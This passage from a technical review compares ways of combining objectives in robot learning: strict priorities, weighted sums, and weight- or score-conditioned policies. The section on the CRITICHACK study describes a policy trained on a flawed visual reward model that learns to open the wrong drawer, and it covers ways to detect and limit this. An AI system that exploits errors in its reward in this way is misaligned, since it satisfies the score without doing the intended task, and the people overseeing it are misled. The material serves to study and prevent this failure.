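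A weighted sum can imitate such an order if the engineer knows the range of the scores. Suppose the penalty for an impassable step equals the penalty for 30 metres of grass. On a short route with 10 metres of grass, the sum correctly favours the grass. On a long route with 40 metres of grass, the same weights send the robot into the step. In general, if the lower-priority penalty varies by up to R and any real difference in the higher-priority penalty is at least d, the ratio of the higher-priority weight to the lower-priority weight must exceed R/d. Longer routes raise R, so a ratio that works on one delivery can fail on the next. If the higher-priority penalty varies continuously, as an estimate of risk does, d can be arbitrarily small and no finite ratio is always enough.

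A strict order applied literally also has a drawback, because the robot would drive any distance on lawns to reduce the estimated risk of a step by a millionth. Jia and How therefore treat candidate paths as equal on a criterion if their costs differ by less than a set tolerance, which allows a small, bounded trade between criteria.

Their method changes the output of a frozen policy while the robot runs. The policy is a diffusion or flow-matching model that proposes 16 candidate paths. Let g be the cost with priority, such as the risk of an impassable step, and f the preference cost, such as contact with lawns. The method repeatedly adjusts the points u that define each path:

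u ← u − η (∇f + λ∇g)

λ = max( 0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖² )

φ = min( αg, β‖∇g‖² )

Here η is the step size, and ∇f and ∇g are the directions in which the two costs rise fastest. φ is the rate at which g must fall. It is large when the path is risky, zero when the risk is zero, and limited by the local gradient. If reducing the preference cost f already lowers g fast enough, λ is zero and the method only reduces f. Otherwise, λ is the smallest correction that makes g fall at the required rate.

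The multiplier λ acts as a weight, but the method recomputes it at every step. For example, if ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−0.6, 0.8), g = 0.5 and α = β = 1, then φ is 0.5, λ is 1.1, and the path moves in the direction opposite to (0.34, 0.88), which lowers both costs. If the preference is ten times as steep, so that ∇f = (10, 0), λ rises to 6.5 and g still falls at a rate of 0.5. With a fixed weight of 1.1, g would instead rise at a rate of 4.9.

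The protection of g is only approximate because the calculation uses the slope at the current path, so a large step can still raise the risk.

After these adjustments, the method chooses one path. It first discards every candidate whose risk exceeds the lowest by more than the tolerance, even if that candidate does well on lawns. It then filters the rest by preference, and then by progress towards the goal. If the policy has a network that estimates the value of a path, that estimate breaks any remaining tie.

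#### Deliveries past lawns and kerbs

Jia and How tested the method on 60 simulated door-to-door deliveries of 9 to 66 metres. The straight-line route crossed a lawn in 55 deliveries and a step of at least 10 centimetres in 43, but every delivery had a route that used only pavement. The table gives averages over three repeats.

| Method | Goals reached, of 60 | Lawn per delivery | Deliveries with no lawn | Failures at a high step | Distance driven |
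|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Priority filter only | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum, three settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Full method | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The full method did better on both costs than every weighted sum, but added about nine metres of driving per delivery. The weighted sums barely changed the distance, which suggests that they mostly adjusted the original routes slightly instead of finding detours. The researchers picked the three settings from 12 combinations of weight and step size, using seven deliveries. A larger search might have found a better setting, though the variation in route length is a good reason to doubt that any single weight would suit every route.

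Over the three repeats, the method failed 12 times. Three failures were simulator faults, and six happened when the goal was behind the robot, a position the frozen policy can't represent. In the remaining three, the robot followed a stretch of low-penalty ground into a dead end and couldn't climb back onto the pavement. The priorities were right in those cases, but the method's lookahead was short.

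#### Manipulation, where a tuned weight does as well

On LIBERO, the robot should keep the object it carries away from other dishes and, with higher priority, out of the table and other solid objects. The researchers used eight tasks and 80 starting states, again with three repeats.

| Method | Success | Distance carried too close to other dishes | Worst violation of the higher-priority cost |
|---|---|---|---|
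| Frozen policy | 72% | 0.408 m | 0.213 |
| Weighted sum | 78% | 0.348 m | 0.068 |
| Strict priorities | 81% | 0.355 m | 0.066 |

The last two rows are too close to separate, and Jia and How claim no advantage here. They had expected this because the tasks are short and the costs stay within a similar range across attempts. A weight of 100, chosen on two other tasks, was enough to keep the order.

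They then measured how hard it is to find a good weight. In a simulated task, an arm moves a rod through a field of six fixed cylinders along a requested route, and any contact ends the attempt. They varied the weight on avoiding the cylinders from 0.001 to 1,000 in powers of ten. The weighted sum succeeded in 35% of attempts at the lowest weight and 45% at 0.01. It reached 100% only at a weight of 1, and stayed at 90% from 10 upwards. The strict-priority method reached 100% at every α from 0.1 to 1,000.

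The routes strengthen the evidence against heavy weights, which looks weak from success rates alone because the gap between 100% and 90% is only four of the 40 attempts at each setting. At large weights, the arm swung around the cylinders instead of going through the requested gaps. Its success rate was close to the frozen policy's because it was no longer following the preference. A fixed weight pushes the rod away whenever it is near a cylinder, and a larger weight pushes it harder. With strict priorities, raising α has no further effect once the risk is falling as fast as φ allows.

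The best weight also depended on the step size. At a step size of 8, w = 1 succeeded every time. At 32, its success rate fell to 55.6%, while w = 0.1 reached 73.3%. The strict-priority method used the same α throughout and succeeded 100% of the time at a step size of 8 and 75.0% at 32.

Changing one weight can make a working set of weights fail. In a toy problem, a path should, in order of priority, avoid walls, avoid lawns, and be short. Only five of 20 weight settings avoided every wall. Weights of 30 on walls and 3 on lawns worked about as well as strict priorities, but raising the lawn weight to 10 sent the path into a wall in 189 of 200 attempts.

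All of these experiments steer a frozen policy. The priorities aren't used in training, so the results don't show that a policy trained with strict priorities would outperform one trained on a weighted sum. Steering also can't produce behaviour far from what the policy already proposes.

### When the policy exploits a faulty score

So far the scores have measured what they were supposed to, and only the way of combining them was in question. But a learned score can have errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy on the success probability that *Robometer*, the reward model for manipulation, assigned to images of each attempt.

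The robot succeeded more often, but it also failed more often by opening the upper drawer instead. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Score used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer* | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the middle drawer really opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

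The pattern held on a physical arm. After training on *Robometer* in simulation, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the true opening. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong openings.

Checking the reward model's accuracy wouldn't have helped much either. *Robometer* scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were easy to spot because the robot had achieved nothing. When it compared a success with a wrong-drawer failure, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

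#### How a weight enlarges the error

The policy that best balances a score r against a penalty for leaving the initial policy multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Multiplying the score by a weight w changes this factor to exp(wr/β), so doubling the weight has the same effect as halving β. On the drawer task, the average *Robometer* score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt of a given kind had exactly the average score for that kind and β were 1, the best policy would behave as follows:

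| Weight on the learned score | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

In this calculation, successes score higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both become more common because they replace attempts with much lower scores. When the weight is small, a kind of attempt becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts.

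When the weight is large, the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. Some sequences that opened the wrong drawer had the top scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

A lighter weight, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the initial policy, slows the damage but does not prevent it. When training started from another initial policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1 and 8.4 points. Stopping early would have avoided some of the added failures but lost most of the improvement in success.

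#### How other criteria can limit it

Adding a reliable criterion helps if its weight is large enough. Suppose the total is w times the *Robometer* score plus v for a true success. Given the averages above, wrong-drawer failures become less common under light training only if 0.61w is below the overall average of 0.32w + 0.172v, which requires v to be at least 1.7 times w. A penalty that applies only to wrong-drawer failures could be much smaller, about a third of w. An engineer who knows which mistake to expect can correct it with a small penalty, while a general success term needs a larger weight than the faulty score. These thresholds are specific to this initial policy, and Luo and colleagues didn't test such weighted sums.

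They also tested multiplying the *Robometer* score by a verifier's estimate of whether each attempt had succeeded. The verifier was a small classifier trained on labels from the simulator. A convincing image of the wrong drawer then received little reward, because the verifier's low estimate scaled down the whole score. Success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 0.6, whereas with *Robometer* alone success rose by 8.4 and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8. However, training on the verifier alone worked equally well, so adding *Robometer* had no measurable benefit.

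It takes less work to look for the error before training. The engineer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and checks whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. On a task of stacking a red cube on a block, this check predicted that training with *Robometer* would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check matched the results in all nine sets of training runs, seven of which were predicted in advance.

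When training runs in simulation, Luo and colleagues can also correct the score without labels. After each attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, render the images again and score the new images with *Robometer*. An opened upper drawer then adds nothing to the score, because it appears closed. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as when training used the true opening.

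A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the neighbouring drawers.

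## Policies that keep the criteria separate

If a policy was trained on fixed weights, an engineer has to retrain it with new weights to get a different trade-off. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid retraining. A weight-conditioned policy receives the weights as an input, so a user can change them after training. A score-conditioned policy instead receives a target score for each criterion, such as a high score for speed and an average one for smoothness, and needs no weights.

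### Weights as an input

A weight-conditioned policy π(a | s, w) gives the probability of action a in situation s at weights w. During training, the code draws random weights for each attempt, usually nonnegative and summing to one, and keeps them fixed until the attempt ends. The policy's reward is the sum of the criteria under those weights. One network therefore trains on many trade-offs, and what it learns about grasping a handle at one setting can help at others.

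The weighted sum still defines the goal at each setting, so linear weights can't select trade-offs where the Pareto front bends inward. However, the user can set the weights while the robot is already at work.

Many of these methods also estimate future reward separately for each criterion, then apply the weights to the estimates:

V(s, w) = w_1 V_1(s, w) + … + w_n V_n(s, w)

Each V_i still depends on the weights, because the weights change the robot's behaviour. But each V_i has to predict only one kind of reward, instead of a total whose makeup changes from attempt to attempt.

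*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) trained a weight-conditioned policy for a simulated robot that searches houses for an object. The five criteria are time, path length, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. The paper compared the policy with separate policies, each trained with one criterion fixed at four times the weight of any other.

| Criterion with the largest weight | Success, one weight-conditioned policy | Success, separate policies |
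|---|---|---|
| Time | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Path length | 65.0% | 61.1% |
| Exploring the house | 68.0% | 20.0% |
| Seeing many objects | 65.0% | 61.1% |
| Safety | 50.0% | 48.0% |

The weight-conditioned policy matched or beat the separate policies on success, but most of the differences are too small to mean much. One reported success rate, 61.1%, can't come from the stated 100 test episodes, though it fits 11 successes in 18 attempts. The one large gap occurs because the separate policy trained to explore did little else. Its attempts lasted 351 steps on average, versus 159 for the weight-conditioned policy, and it earned a much higher exploration score. The weight-conditioned policy responded less strongly to the exploration weight, so it kept finding the object.

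### MO-VLA

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to a VLA for manipulation. Their method, MO-VLA, first trains the model to imitate demonstrations. It then freezes the vision-language part and uses reinforcement learning to train the part that outputs actions, with random weights on efficiency and safety.

The weights enter through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which rescales and shifts the activations h inside the action network:

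h′ = δ(w) × h + β(w)

Small learned networks compute δ and β from the weights. At the start, δ is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so reinforcement learning begins from the behaviour the robot learned by imitation.

Two critics each estimate the future efficiency reward and the future safety reward separately. To avoid overestimating, the method computes the weighted total for each critic and trains on the estimates from the critic with the lower total. The action network then minimizes

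L = −[w_eff Q_eff + w_safe Q_safe] + α × (squared distance from the imitated action)

where Q_eff and Q_safe are the critic's estimates for the chosen action. The constant α falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, which gives the policy more freedom to depart from the demonstrations.

The safety reward favours small actions and low jerk. It doesn't measure contact force or collisions, so a heavier safety weight encourages gentler commands but doesn't directly penalize knocking something over.

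At run time, a language model splits the user's request into an instruction and a set of weights. For example, "Open the drawer carefully" becomes "open the drawer" with weights of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on safety. Yang and colleagues tested five adverbs, from "rapidly" to "precisely", on the drawer task. The policy shifted gradually from efficiency to safety, and at each extreme it came close to a policy trained only for that criterion.

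They also measured success on eight simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The single-reward baseline is iRe-VLA, an earlier method for fine-tuning VLAs by reinforcement learning.

| Task | Imitation only | Single reward | MO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Open drawer | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| Hammer | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Close drawer | 55% | 89% | 81% |
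| Open door | 65% | 84% | 79% |
| Close tap | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Open tap | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Average | 64% | 88% | 90% |

The single-reward baseline did better at closing the drawer and opening the door, and tied on the button. The averages are two points apart, so being able to change the trade-off reduced overall success only slightly. But the two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the criteria separate. MO-VLA's figures are averages over many weight settings, which could hide poor results at extreme weights.

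On the drawer task, MO-VLA clearly outperformed Hwang and colleagues' method, which the researchers had adapted to the same vision-language model. The adapted method joins the weights to the visual features and learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains only on fresh attempts. MO-VLA uses FiLM and algorithms that reuse stored attempts. The two therefore differ in both conditioning method and learning algorithm.

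Performance fell in an ablation that replaced FiLM with joined inputs. However, this also changed the input size, so the action network had to start from random parameters instead of its pretrained ones. The result therefore doesn't show that FiLM is a better way to supply the weights.

### Turning words into weights

Yang and colleagues do not report testing whether people who say "carefully" want a 70% weight on safety. Hwang and colleagues tested this kind of translation from words to weights by comparing predicted weights with those that human experts chose for the same scenarios. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of weights have the same ratios.

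| Source of the weights | Amount of input | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction read by ChatGPT | 1 instruction | 0.48–0.61 |
| Human demonstration | 1 demonstration | 0.71 |
| Choices between single attempts | 50 choices | 0.36 |
| Choices between single attempts | 500 choices | 0.90 |
| Choices between groups of two attempts | 25 choices | 0.94 |

ChatGPT's similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because equal weights would score above zero without using the instruction. Equal weights would score 0.45 if an expert put all the weight on one of the five criteria, and 0.63 if the expert split it between two.

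People then judged which of two attempts better suited a described scenario. The robot had made only one of the attempts for that scenario. People picked that one 60% of the time with ChatGPT's weights and 65% with weights from group choices, compared with 50% for guessing. So even good weights produced differences that people often missed or disagreed about.

The right weights may also depend on where the robot is. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that sets a navigation policy's weights based on a user's comments and the robot's surroundings.

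### Weight-conditioned walking robots

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained weight-conditioned policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. In one task, the robot gets up from the floor and has to balance saving energy against withstanding pushes. The researchers train a critic for each criterion and another for the task itself, then combine the normalized advantages:

A = w_energy A_energy + w_push A_push + A_task

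The task advantage keeps its full weight at every setting. This matters because a robot could save the most energy by staying on the floor.

The table gives averages from 1,000 simulated robots at each setting. The last row shows a standing-up method with a fixed reward, based on work by Huang, Ren and colleagues.

| Weight on energy | Weight on withstanding pushes | Energy used | Still standing after strong pushes |
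|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 J | 62.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 68.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 J | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 92.0% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 J | 96.6% |
| Fixed reward | – | 550 J | 69.2% |

At equal weights, the weight-conditioned policy used less energy than the fixed-reward policy and stayed up more often. Li and colleagues also compared it with policies each trained at one fixed setting of the same two weights, which is a better test of weight conditioning. It performed about as well as those policies at the matching settings, both in this task and in a walking task that trades stride length against stability.

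The robot's behaviour doesn't change evenly with the weights. Raising the push weight from 0 to 0.25 adds about 6 points of stability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 16. A user therefore can't assume that a setting midway between two others will produce intermediate behaviour to the same degree. The policy also transferred to a physical G1. However, the network's method of blending its internal experts works mainly for two criteria.

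In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) let the user of a Unitree Go2 set three weights, for tracking commands, stability and efficiency. Terms such as those for foot contacts and posture stay fixed, because a user has no reason to adjust them and a bad setting could make the robot fall. In difficult test conditions, this design led to falls in 6% of attempts, compared with up to 21.8% for the alternatives they tried.

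They then ran 100 weight settings in simulation. For 67 of them, no other setting did at least as well on all three criteria and better on one. Different weights would have improved on the other 33, although chance variation may explain some of these cases. On the physical robot, changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the largest body tilt by up to 59.0%, compared with balanced weights. These are the best reductions for each measure, so a user shouldn't expect all three at once.

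### Checking that the weights control the behaviour

A weight-conditioned policy can learn to ignore a weight or respond to it in the wrong direction. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* tests for this in three computer games by correlating the rank of each weight with the rank of the score it should raise. A correlation of 1 means that a larger weight always brings a higher score.

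In Tetris, the correlations between the weights on the three criteria and their matching scores were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect (0.06). In Snake, raising one weight tended to lower its matching score (−0.66), which the paper suggests may point to a badly designed reward.

Hypervolume scores didn't reveal these failures. In Snake and the battle game, an ordinary PPO policy that couldn't receive weights had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned one and tended to reach better peak results. The flexibility of weight conditioning therefore came with some loss of performance.

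Where training combines the criteria also affects control. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids with weights on energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They applied the weights to the rewards, to the advantages or to the separate PPO losses, and repeated the experiment in two software frameworks.

| Framework and measure | Rewards | Advantages | Losses |
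|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions: response to a criterion's own weight | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ProtoMotions: change in the other criteria | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ProtoMotions: task reward | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MimicKit: response to a criterion's own weight | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| MimicKit: change in the other criteria | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| MimicKit: task reward | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

In ProtoMotions, weighting the rewards made the robot respond twice as strongly and follow its commands much better than weighting the advantages or losses. In MimicKit, the choice of what to weight made little difference to the response or the task reward. Weighting the rewards disturbed the other criteria more in both frameworks, and no option was best throughout.

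The disturbance measure also counts some changes that the user asked for. The weights sum to one, so raising the weight on arm swing lowers the weight on smoothness. Part of the resulting fall in smoothness is therefore a trade-off the user requested.

### Changing the weights during motion

A user may not be able to adjust weights quickly enough while a robot is moving. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) use a second network to adjust them in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their Go2 robot carries loose, stacked boxes on a flat board over slopes and steps. Moving fast can topple the boxes, but too much caution can keep the robot from making progress.

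The researchers first train a policy with random weights on movement and payload stability. They then freeze this policy and train the second network to choose new weights every 0.08 seconds. This network receives data only on the robot's own motion and joints, and the boxes have no sensors. During one crossing of a steep slope, the payload weight was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as it set off, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

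The comparison policy was trained on nearly the same reward terms, but with fixed weights. On the physical robot, the adaptive system succeeded in 68 of 80 trials (85.0%) and the fixed-weight policy in 54 (67.5%). The trials covered two slopes and two steps, each tested with two boxes and with three.

The simulation results give less support to changing the weights during motion:

| Method | Average success in simulation |
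|---|---|
| Policy trained with fixed weights | 67.1% |
| Weights adjusted during motion | 69.9% |
| Weight-conditioned policy, best constant weights for each condition | 73.8% |

The last row is a demanding standard, because the researchers chose the weights for each terrain and number of boxes after seeing the results. Still, constant weights could have done better than the adjusting network if someone had known which ones to use. Namura and colleagues add that even one constant setting for all conditions can be competitive, though finding it takes a search. The network's main benefit may therefore be avoiding this search.

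The system also still uses fixed weights. The second network trains on a weighted sum of its own, with weights such as 1.5 for tracking the commanded speed and 2.0 for keeping each box centred, so the designer must still decide how much a delay matters relative to a shifted box.

### Scores as an input

Torne and colleagues use no weights in Freeform Preference Learning. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each criterion, or marks them as equal. Annotators named the criteria themselves for a task in which the robot moves toast onto a plate. They compared 295 pairs and used 41 different labels, including several for the same idea. The researchers supplied the criteria for the other three real tasks.

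A single vision-language model is trained as the reward model for all the criteria. It receives the images from an attempt and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Because the criterion is part of the text, what the model learns about one label, such as "fast", can carry over to a similar one, such as "speed". As in *MAPL*, the loss has a separate Bradley–Terry term for each criterion, so training doesn't require a judgment about whether speed matters more than hygiene.

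The model then scores every recorded attempt, and the researchers standardize the scores on each criterion. They write these scores into the robot's instruction, for example "speed: 0.5, smooth: -0.8". The policy, based on the VLA π0.5, learns by imitation to produce the actions that the robot took in the attempt with those scores:

maximize the sum over steps of log π( recorded action | observation, task, scores of the attempt )

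Bad attempts are useful because their low scores let the policy learn to tell them apart from good ones. The user enters high scores to get good behaviour. The researchers can then collect new attempts from the policy, have people compare them, and repeat the cycle.

Early comparisons on the shorts-folding task were mostly about whether each fold happened, but as the robot improved, they shifted mostly to wrinkles and final alignment.

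Asking for scores also avoids a limit of linear weights. In the earlier example, a policy scored 0.4 on both speed and gentleness, and no linear weights could rank it above both extreme policies. A user could request those two scores directly if the training data contained suitable attempts.

*π0.7* (2026) uses a similar idea in a large general-purpose robot model. Its training data include the length of each attempt, a quality rating from 1 to 5 and labels for mistakes. A user can then prompt the robot to work fast, at high quality and without mistakes.

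### Results on real robots

Torne and colleagues ran 20 attempts per method on each of four tasks with a Franka arm. The baseline with the best average performance imitates the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts. Another baseline uses the same score conditioning as the main method but trains on a single overall preference. The version in the table used extra comparisons to bring its number of labels closer to the main method's.

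| Task | Imitating successes | One overall score | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. The cube task favours separate scores by design, since it has three possible bowls and an overall quality score doesn't specify which one the user wants. Without that task, the averages are 73% for separate scores and 40% for imitating successes, still a gain of 33 points.

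None of the real-robot baselines adds up the separate scores, so these results are evidence against using a single overall judgment, but they don't test a weighted sum.

### Separate scores against a weighted sum

The simulated tests include an average of the separate scores, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. In object rearrangement, the robot must put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. In the peg task, it must put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The last column gives results for the same policies when the user asks for the left-hand peg. Throughput in the peg tasks is roughly the number of successes per 300 steps.

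| Method | Object rearrangement, success | Right peg, throughput | Left peg, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitating successes | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Conditioning on progress towards success | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Average of the separate scores | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| One overall score, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| One overall score, same number of labels | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
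| Separate scores | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

On object rearrangement, averaging the scores reached 0.18 and keeping them separate reached 0.84. This gap is weaker evidence against weighted sums than it appears, because the two methods also train the policy differently. The averaging method imitates all the attempts without giving the policy their scores, and weights each attempt by the exponential of its combined score. The printed formula sums the scores, so an attempt whose total is 3 higher counts about 20 times as much. A few attempts could then dominate training.

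The policies with one overall score help distinguish between the two explanations. They use the same score conditioning as the main method and reached 0.73 to 0.79 without separate criteria. Much of the gap between 0.18 and 0.84 may therefore come from how the policy was trained. The difference between 0.79 and 0.84 is smaller than the standard error of either result.

The peg task provides better evidence for separate scores. The left peg had both fast and slow demonstrations, but the right peg had only slow ones. With separate scores, the policy reached the right peg every time and took 253 steps on average. With one overall score, it succeeded in 89% to 95% of attempts and took 392 to 396 steps. Both methods condition the policy on scores, so the difference in training doesn't explain this gap.

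An example suggests why keeping the scores separate helps. Suppose a fast attempt on the left peg scores +1 for speed and −1 for the peg, while a slow attempt on the right peg scores −1 and +1. With equal weights, both total 0, so the total doesn't specify which behaviour the policy should produce. A fast placement on the right peg would total 2, which no demonstration reaches. With separate scores, the user can request +1 for speed and +1 for the peg, values that each appear in the demonstrations, though never together.

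When the user asked for the left peg, the policies with one overall score put the nut there in 96% to 97% of attempts, although Torne and colleagues conclude that only their method can be steered between the pegs. Those policies took 377 to 391 steps, compared with 242 for Torne and colleagues' method, so the clearer advantage of separate scores is in getting the nut onto the chosen peg quickly.

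A direct test would condition one policy on the separate scores and another on their weighted sum, with the same data and training method. The researchers didn't run that comparison. They also argue that a single total makes it easier for a policy to exploit errors in the reward, but their experiments don't measure this.

### What the flexibility costs

Covering many trade-offs takes more training. Namura and colleagues used eight graphics processors and 16,384 simulated robots for their weight-conditioned policy, twice as many of each as for the fixed-weight policy, and also trained the adjusting network. This may still take less computation than training a separate policy for each of several trade-offs.

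Separate scores also need more human judgments. In the study by Torne and colleagues, annotators produced each label about 1.85 times as fast when they judged several criteria per pair, because they had to watch the videos only once. At that rate, judging five criteria still takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall answer.

The user of a score-conditioned policy must choose the targets. A target of 2.0 means two standard deviations above the average recorded attempt, which is hard to relate to seconds or newtons. Its meaning also changes if researchers add better attempts to the dataset and standardize the scores again. Very high targets on every criterion may describe an attempt unlike any in the data, or one that is physically impossible. Torne and colleagues leave automatic target selection to future work. Adding a criterion also requires retraining the policy.

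Users who set weights can't request something impossible, but someone who sets safety to 0.7 still doesn't know how many seconds that will add. Fitting the weights to the user's choices can help, as can showing the user what the robot does at several settings.

Some settings should not be available. In the payload study, payload weights below 0.4 often made the robot drop the boxes. A developer can restrict the range of weights, keep essential terms at a fixed weight as in *PROMO*, or give those terms strict priority. Each option limits the trade-offs users can choose, and the developer chooses the whole trade-off for users who never change the default.
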